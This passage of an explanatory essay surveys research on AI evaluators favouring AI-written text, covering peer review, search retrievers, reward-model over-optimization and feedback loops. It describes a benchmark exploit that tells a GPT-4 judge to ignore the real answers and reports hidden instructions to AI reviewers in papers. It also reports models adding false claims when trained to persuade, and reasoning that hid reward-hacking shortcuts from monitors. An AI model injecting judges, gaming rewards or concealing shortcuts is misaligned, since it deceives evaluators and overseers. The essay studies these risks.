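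The test had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of five points, so a large one is unlikely. A small one could have gone unnoticed. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

The order of the texts also mattered. In the runs where Żatuchin could check this, a typical evaluator picked whichever text was in a particular position for 40% of the items. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so this bias pulled the results toward an even split and may have hidden some of the preference for AI text.

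### Do models recognise their own writing?

The idea that models favour their own writing because they recognise it became prominent in 2024. According to Xu and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own text to some extent, and that the models better at this favoured their own text more.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation for apparent self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one by mistake. They replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's and had the first model judge again. If it picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time, only five percentage points can be self-preference.

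They applied this control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons, and it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In their version of Panickssery and colleagues' test on news summaries, the self-preference reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior ones.

Some self-preference remained after the control, especially in larger models. On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 picked its own wrong answers 65% of the time, and 23 percentage points of that remained. The control can't separate favouritism from shared reasoning errors, though, because a model that made a mistake when answering may make the same mistake when judging.

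Other recent results are also mixed. Żatuchin cites a 2026 test in which 20 evaluators compared pairs of equally good texts. Eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. Other studies Żatuchin cites found that evaluators favoured models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points. Models can also appear to recognise their own text when they are judging quality. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) lists an earlier study in which a "quality heuristic" dominated, which suggests that the models tended to claim whichever text they thought was better.

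A model can favour its own writing without recognising it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that LLMs rated their own feedback to students higher than human experts did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower. It cites research showing that LLM evaluators give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. That would explain why using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias.

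### Search models that rank AI text higher

Search models also tend to favor AI-written text, which researchers call source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) recounts the discovery of this bias in common neural retrievers, which compare meanings instead of exact words, and proposes that they overrate text with low perplexity.

More recent evidence suggests that this preference may come from how retrievers are trained. Developers often train them on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and passages in which people have marked the passages relevant to each query. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with AI versions meant to keep the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored the AI versions in every collection, though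 not every gap was statistically significant. The other eight had no consistent preference.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of those other retrievers on MS MARCO. They scored preference from −1, if the top five results were all AI-written, to +1, if all were human-written. After training, SimCSE's score on MS MARCO's own passages fell from +0.38 to −0.05, and Contriever's fell from +0.28 to +0.01. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports the same kind of shift on two other collections.

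Retrievers probably rank AI text higher because the passages people marked as relevant tended to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest, and the AI versions tended to share those features. A retriever that learns to associate those features with relevance will favor AI text even though nobody trained it to do so.

Perplexity alone explains little of this bias. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was about −0.02 to −0.03, and when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity inside the retrievers, it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing the training examples for features such as fluency, and also by removing the part of the retriever's internal representation that reflected those features.

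These tests compare each human passage with a close AI paraphrase. Not every AI rewrite of a web page will rank higher, since many of the rewrites in *SAGEO Arena* fell in the rankings when they changed the words people search for.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-assisted papers?

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, several researchers review and score it. Many reviewers now use LLMs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as fully AI-generated.

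Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences and used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews had AI help. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale for papers without AI help and by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The larger difference for AI-assisted papers looks like favouritism.

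But AI-assisted reviewers were lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They found no clear sign of it among accepted papers. There were few AI-assisted papers at each level of quality, so the study can't rule out a modest bias.

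Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o were a bigger problem. They gave almost every paper a score between 6 and 7, so they barely distinguished good papers from bad ones.

A simulation called *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a much larger advantage for AI authors. AI reviewers preferred the AI-written paper in 66% of direct comparisons and the human-written one in 26%. They accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. Most AI-assisted papers at real conferences, by contrast, presumably had human authors who used AI for part of the text.

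### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

AI reviewers also respond to changes in wording. In what they called "paper laundering", Baumann and colleagues gave models 60 ICLR papers with their AI reviews and asked for rewrites of the papers, which cost about 25 cents each. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten.

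The rewrites added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", and some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The researchers concluded that the papers hadn't really improved, but they judged this from the changes in the text. They didn't have humans review both versions, so part of the gain in scores could reflect clearer writing. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This could be self-preference, since both rewriting models were GPT models, or GPT reviewers may respond more to any rewrite.

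*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewriting only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of the text, could substantially raise AI reviewers' ratings. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) used the AI reviewer's feedback to revise the presentation over several rounds without changing the methods or results, which also raised scores.

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that five AI reviewers generally scored a paper higher when it claimed to be original and lower when it was cautious, though the effect varied between models. It points out that software scoring an abstract can detect a claim of originality but can't verify it.

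Reviewers shouldn't ignore presentation altogether, because clarity legitimately matters, as *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) acknowledges. But replacing "we find" with "we are the first to show" tells the reviewer nothing more about the experiment.

Baumann and colleagues point out that human reviewers' biases vary from person to person. One rewriting method, however, raised scores from several AI models. In their data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at .49 with one another but only .15 with human scores. A second AI reviewer at a conference may therefore make the same mistake as the first.

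### What authors do and what conferences allow

These experiments show what authors could gain from AI-written text, but they don't measure how many authors try to gain it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI help in only 3.3% of papers at ICLR 2025, compared with 26.7% of reviews. They looked for words typical of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed text from other models. Some researchers have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, a practice that became public in 2025.

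The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejects papers with such instructions but lets authors use LLMs to write. Baumann and colleagues note that laundering a paper therefore breaks no current conference rule, although authors remain responsible for any false statement the model adds.

Large AI conferences have different rules on whether reviewers can use LLMs. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to write reviews with them, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited this. ICML 2026 let authors choose between reviewers who could use LLMs to understand papers and polish reviews and reviewers who couldn't use them at all. Some reviewers agreed to the stricter rule and then broke it. The organisers detected this with watermarked copies of papers and rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total.

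Some conferences are testing AI reviews before relying on them. NeurIPS 2026 designed an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work with or without AI help. Senior reviewers then judge the results without knowing who had help. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, planned to show AI reviews only to authors who opted in, and only after they had replied to their human reviewers. These AI reviews don't affect the decision on a paper, so authors have nothing to gain by writing for an AI reviewer.

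### The incentive to let AI write

A writer who expects an AI evaluator has a reason to use AI even if she writes well. If the evaluator would pick a model's summary over hers nine times in ten, she may lose a place to an equally qualified applicant who used a chatbot. This reason is strongest while many of her rivals still write without AI. She probably doesn't need to know which model the employer uses, since evaluators mostly seem to prefer the same kind of writing.

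Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax". People who can't or won't pay it face discrimination, and those who pay are buying protection from a bias that has nothing to do with what they offer. The tax can be small, at 25 cents a paper, but people who don't know they need to pay it still face the discrimination.

The incentive to use AI-written text is weaker when a person also reads it, because some recruiters and admissions officers mark down writing that sounds like AI. In Laurito and colleagues' study, people and AI evaluators disagreed sharply about product descriptions, but both preferred GPT-4's versions of scientific abstracts, so writers of abstracts may not face this conflict.

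If buyers and AI shopping assistants had the same preferences as in that study, 36% of people and 89% of assistants would choose GPT-4's description over a human one. A seller who had to pick one description would do better with GPT-4's once assistants chose for just over a quarter of buyers, even though most people who read the descriptions themselves would still prefer the human one.

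## What follows when AI writes for AI evaluators

A seller who wants AI shopping assistants to choose her headphones can let software write the description. It can produce a hundred versions, test them on a similar assistant, keep the winner and start again, and no person has to read any of them before the product goes on sale. If AI writers respond to evaluators as people have, there is an argument that this will end badly. It has four premises:

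1. AI evaluators reward some features that add no merit.
2. AI writers get enough feedback to find those features.
3. Producing those features is cheaper than writing a better text.
4. The adapted text returns to the evaluator as training data, sources or examples.

The conclusion is that scores will rise while texts become more alike and less informative. If adapted text changes the evaluator, the changed evaluator then changes what AI writes, creating a feedback loop. Without that loop, we would expect only the kind of gaming found in essay tests. The premises don't quite establish that texts will become more alike, because evaluators with different weaknesses would reward different kinds of text. That part of the conclusion also requires evaluators to reward similar qualities, as many seem to.

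### Winning with the same answer every time

There is already good evidence that AI evaluators reward things other than merit. For example, they strongly prefer AI-written product descriptions that people like less. The most extreme example comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a study of tests in which an LLM judges other models' answers. One of these tests, AlpacaEval 2.0, used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The researchers submitted a "model" that gave the same answer to every instruction.

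Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The answer that worked copied the format in which GPT-4 received the texts. It told GPT-4 to ignore the real answers, then supplied a fake instruction to output nothing and two fake empty answers. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of two identical answers, and the researchers had labelled the fakes so that this counted as a win. The full answer won 76.8% of comparisons after adjustment for length. Adding a string of gibberish raised that to 86.5%, while the best verified result for a real model was 57.5%.

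The researchers found the gibberish by making random changes and keeping those that worked. They used ten instructions from a public collection and never needed the test's own. This supports the premises about feedback and cost, since a few hundred rounds of trial and error replaced building a better model.

But the judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, and the trick exploited its confusion about a form rather than its writing preferences, which would be harder for test designers to fix. The failure of the boastful answers is also mildly reassuring, because even this judge didn't reward answers just for claiming to be good.

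### Pushing a learned score too far

Developers often train LLMs with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when an LLM's answers are optimized more and more strongly for a reward model's score. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one would score higher, then used the smaller models' scores (the proxy) to select the LLM's answers or train the LLM. They checked the results with the large model's score (the criterion).

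At first both scores rose. Then the criterion began to fall while the proxy kept rising, which is called over-optimization. When the researchers generated *n* drafts and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true gain followed a simple formula:

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary output, α is how well the proxy works at first, and β is how quickly it starts to mislead. The true gain peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 drafts, then drops to 0.95 with 1,000 drafts and 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers worked out the formula from results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

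This is a more precise and less pessimistic version of Goodhart's law, because the adaptation improves the writing until the true score peaks. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. A larger writing model gained less, but it didn't exploit the proxy more, and its true score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, worked no better than stopping early.

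The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, so its numbers are out of date. It also can't reveal a flaw that the large and small reward models share, because it treated the large model's scores as the true measure of quality. If both models overrate confident prose, answers could become steadily more confident without any measured drop in quality.

More data may also be a slow remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A formula based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well. That square root is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600.

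A developer who owns the reward model can score every draft, but writers outside the company get much noisier feedback. Martinez describes a 45-day audit of four AI search engines in which two answers shared only about 34% to 42% of their combined sources. The overlap was about as low when the auditors repeated a question within a day, and they suggested asking each question seven or eight times. An AI writer can do that more easily than a person, but the noise makes small changes in wording harder to test.

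### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A test of whether gaming takes less effort than improvement must allow both. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages. One method trained each model on the winning messages, and a second also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

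The table shows results for the second method. If the trained and untrained versions were evenly matched, each would get 50% of the votes. GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source material contradicted or didn't support.

| Model and task | Trained version's votes | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
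| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a model pitching a watch case claimed it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, a model writing a post about a bombing raised the death toll from the article's 78 to 80. The models made such claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. They also used populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

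The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is a serious change, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check for disinformation. The abstract also pairs two results that don't belong together, since the 4.9% gain in vote share was Llama's and the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's.

Deception can't explain most of the gain in sales. After training, Llama wrote about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added only 0.3 percentage points to its vote share, which rose by 5.9 points. The rest of the gain must have come from pitches that passed the check. Some of those may have described the product better, and others may have used vague praise such as "high-quality materials". When the researchers showed people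 pairs of Llama's pitches, people preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This doesn't show which kind of change persuaded them, because a buyer who has only the pitch can't check its claims either.

The experiment partly supports the argument. Training for approval made false claims more common in most settings, even though nobody asked for them. But the experiment didn't show that deception was the main way to win, and in one setting false claims became rarer as the model won more votes.

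### Training that reaches a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts that earn a high reward without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Google analysed a small run that wasn't part of any product to estimate how training pressure on the reasoning affects this check.

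*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the proportion of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that no longer exposed the reasoning to this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

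The 61% drop is in the use of certain words, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. Signs of shortcuts rose by 26%. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same amount, the number discussed openly fell by only about a tenth, while the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted the words would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had got worse.

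The result resembles what happened to company reports after the list of negative words came out, but it can happen without any intent to hide something. If reasoning that mentioned a shortcut tended to receive lower rewards, training would make such mentions rarer.

There are also signs that shortcuts are becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds up, developers can make gaming less of an easy path, at least for the kinds of cheating they test for. The report is good evidence if its tests examined what the models did, but tests that relied on what the models wrote about their actions could have been misled in the same way as the word count at Google.

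### Judges that learn along with the writer

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the writer adapted while the evaluator stayed the same. Search engines change, and so do the evaluators in some newer training methods. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed judge with one that kept learning.

Researchers trained a model to write believable abstracts of research papers without telling it the subject. A fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw one real abstract and one generated abstract and had to pick the real one. The judge was told that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. The writer's reward rose steadily, but its abstracts converged on a single theme that wasn't biomedical. By the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, so a check for copied phrases could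 have missed the problem.

The other judge, a Qwen model, trained alongside the writer to tell its latest abstracts from real ones. Once the writer overused a theme, that theme marked an abstract as generated and stopped earning a reward. Nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first but recovered to about its starting level. This is the best evidence here that scores can rise without texts becoming more alike. But the two judges were different models and gave different kinds of reward, so the Qwen judge's continued training may not explain the whole difference.

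The results were even better where there was little room for style. A model trained with a judge that learned only from example answers multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 94.9% of the time, compared with 93.8% when it trained on a direct check of its answers. The model could reliably produce answers that resembled the correct ones only by multiplying correctly.

The results for grant proposals are less reassuring. The researchers trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health proposals from the title alone. People with or working towards a biomedical PhD then tried to pick the generated abstract from a pair in which the other was real. They wrongly picked the real one 55% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The error rate was 44% for the model before training and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models.

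The later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings. The model had only a title to work from, so it must have made those findings up. The judge rewarded abstracts that resembled real ones, which report results. A judge that learned kept the abstracts varied but didn't make them true, so varied, convincing abstracts could leave a reader less well informed than dull, obviously artificial ones. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the writer and the judge real results.

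Researchers can also check a judge with a model from another company. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic and a writer took turns training for three rounds, and Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the outputs to check the original judge. This can expose one judge's peculiarities, but not a preference that both models share.

### When the adapted text comes back

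AI-written text can return to an evaluator as training data for the next model or as a source that a chatbot retrieves. An employer may also give a model last year's successful applications as examples of what to look for.

The best-known warning is about model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues, among others, found that generative models get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Each model learns from a sample of its predecessor's output, and anything the sample leaves out is lost to every later model.

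Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that those studies mostly threw away the old data at each step, whereas old pages stay online when new ones appear. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, later models got worse at predicting real test stories. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, later models did as well as the first or better.

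They also analysed a simple linear model, where the difference is easy to calculate. The table shows roughly how the error grows, with the first model's error set at 1.

| Data for each new model | Error after 10 models | Error after 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All output so far plus the original data | At most 1.5 | At most 1.6 |

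If new data replace the old at each step, every step adds an error of 1. If all the data are kept, the new data are a shrinking share of the whole, so step *i* adds at most 1/*i*², and these additions never total more than about 1.64.

Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse in this sense, but not every loss. With image models, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept all the data, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

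More importantly, these experiments trained models on ordinary samples of a model's output. In the four-premise argument, an evaluator selects which text returns to the training data. Pages that rank highly are more likely to be read, linked to and copied, and successful applications are more likely to become examples. If an evaluator favours a certain style, the text that returns contains more of that style than the writers' average output. Neither side of the model collapse debate tested the effect of this selection.

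The share of chatbot-cited pages that are written by AI would help show how far the loop has progressed through sources. Measuring it depends on an AI detector, and a high share wouldn't prove the argument right, since an AI-written page may be accurate and useful. A better test would be whether cited pages on the same subject contain fewer distinct facts than they used to.

### Where the comparison with people fails

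AI writers can adapt far faster than people. A coaching school may need a year of test results to learn what an essay scorer rewards, while a program can compare thousands of drafts in a day. The program may also be able to practise on an exact copy of the model that will judge its drafts, which no student has been able to do with an examiner.

Shared ancestry seems to make this worse, because the same training could shape both how a model writes and how it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small models. Versions from each stage of training wrote short stories and judged stories from the other family. Training made the stories more predictable to a model from the other family. They became 7% to 9% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) in one family and about 24% less surprising in the other.

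By the best estimate, training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories by as much as one percentage point when the judge was asked which was better. The study used only ten story prompts, so an increase of up to about five points is still possible for the most unequal pairs. Training also made the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories, and worse at judging which was "more creative". One judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

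This weakens the idea that shared training automatically makes a model prefer writing like its own, although these were small models judging fiction. The worry about shared weaknesses remains. A preference for length would help an AI writer as much as a preference for predictable prose, because length is easy to add.

The comparison is too pessimistic in other ways. A student pads because padding takes less time than learning to argue. For an LLM, a padded page and a well-argued one may take the same few seconds and cost the same few cents, so this reason for gaming largely disappears. The result depends on which change raises the score first during training, which in the multiplication task was getting better at multiplication.

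Evaluators also improve faster than human examiners do. Duplicating text once inflated e-rater's scores, but it no longer works on a grader built on GPT-5. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, larger judges generally produced better writers, and Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger writer exploited its evaluator more. If evaluators and writers improve together, writers will not necessarily get better at exploiting evaluators.

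Software can also check some texts without relying on opinion, by running a program or comparing a product description with the manufacturer's specification. Other texts can be judged by an outcome the evaluator doesn't control, such as whether a customer returns the headphones. An assistant that learned from returns could learn to stop recommending pitches that mention silicone when the case is plastic. A conference reviewing papers has no comparable feedback, because it may take years to find out whether a result was right, and rejected papers provide little evidence at all. The argument is therefore much stronger for reviews, essays and personal statements than for code or consumer goods.

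### Loops that settle and loops that run away

Even if all four premises hold, the damage may stop at some point. Suppose people use a stock phrase 10 times per 10,000 words. An evaluator learns from examples and favours the phrase a little, so AI writers use it 1.2 times as often as it appears in the examples. Their text then becomes part of the examples for the next round. The table shows how often the phrase appears in new text.

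| What the evaluator learns from | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest AI text only | 12 | 62 | Runs away |
| 10% human text, 90% latest AI text | 12 | 39 | Runs away |
| Half human text, half latest AI text | 12 | 15 | Settles at 15 |
| All text so far, in equal batches | 12 | 17 | Rises ever more slowly, to 27 after 100 rounds |

The loop settles if the exaggeration times the share of AI text in the examples is less than 1. With an exaggeration of 1.2, human text has to make up more than a sixth of the examples. Below that share, the phrase becomes more common in every round.

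Keeping all the old text greatly slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the human share keeps shrinking as new batches arrive. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose models had no evaluator pushing them to exaggerate, but keeping old data may not be enough when there is one. An evaluator would have to keep the human share from falling, for example by giving human examples a fixed weight.

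Real feedback loops can't amplify a phrase forever, since a text can't consist entirely of one phrase. People also notice overuse and may start avoiding a word, as they did with "delve". This correction depends on someone reading the texts and objecting, and it works better on a conspicuous word than on something subtler, such as slight overconfidence. Even a loop that stabilizes can have a bad result, as with the stable scorer for whom every student pads their writing.

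The writer and the judge may also take turns gaining the advantage. In the training runs by Bou and colleagues, a new trick would fool the learning judge for a while, then the judge's accuracy would recover until the next trick appeared. For the grant abstracts, the researchers kept adding the writer's earlier outputs to the judge's training data, and the judge continued to recognise old tricks while it learned new ones. A search engine could likewise add last year's spam to its judge's training data, and an employer could add last year's applications.
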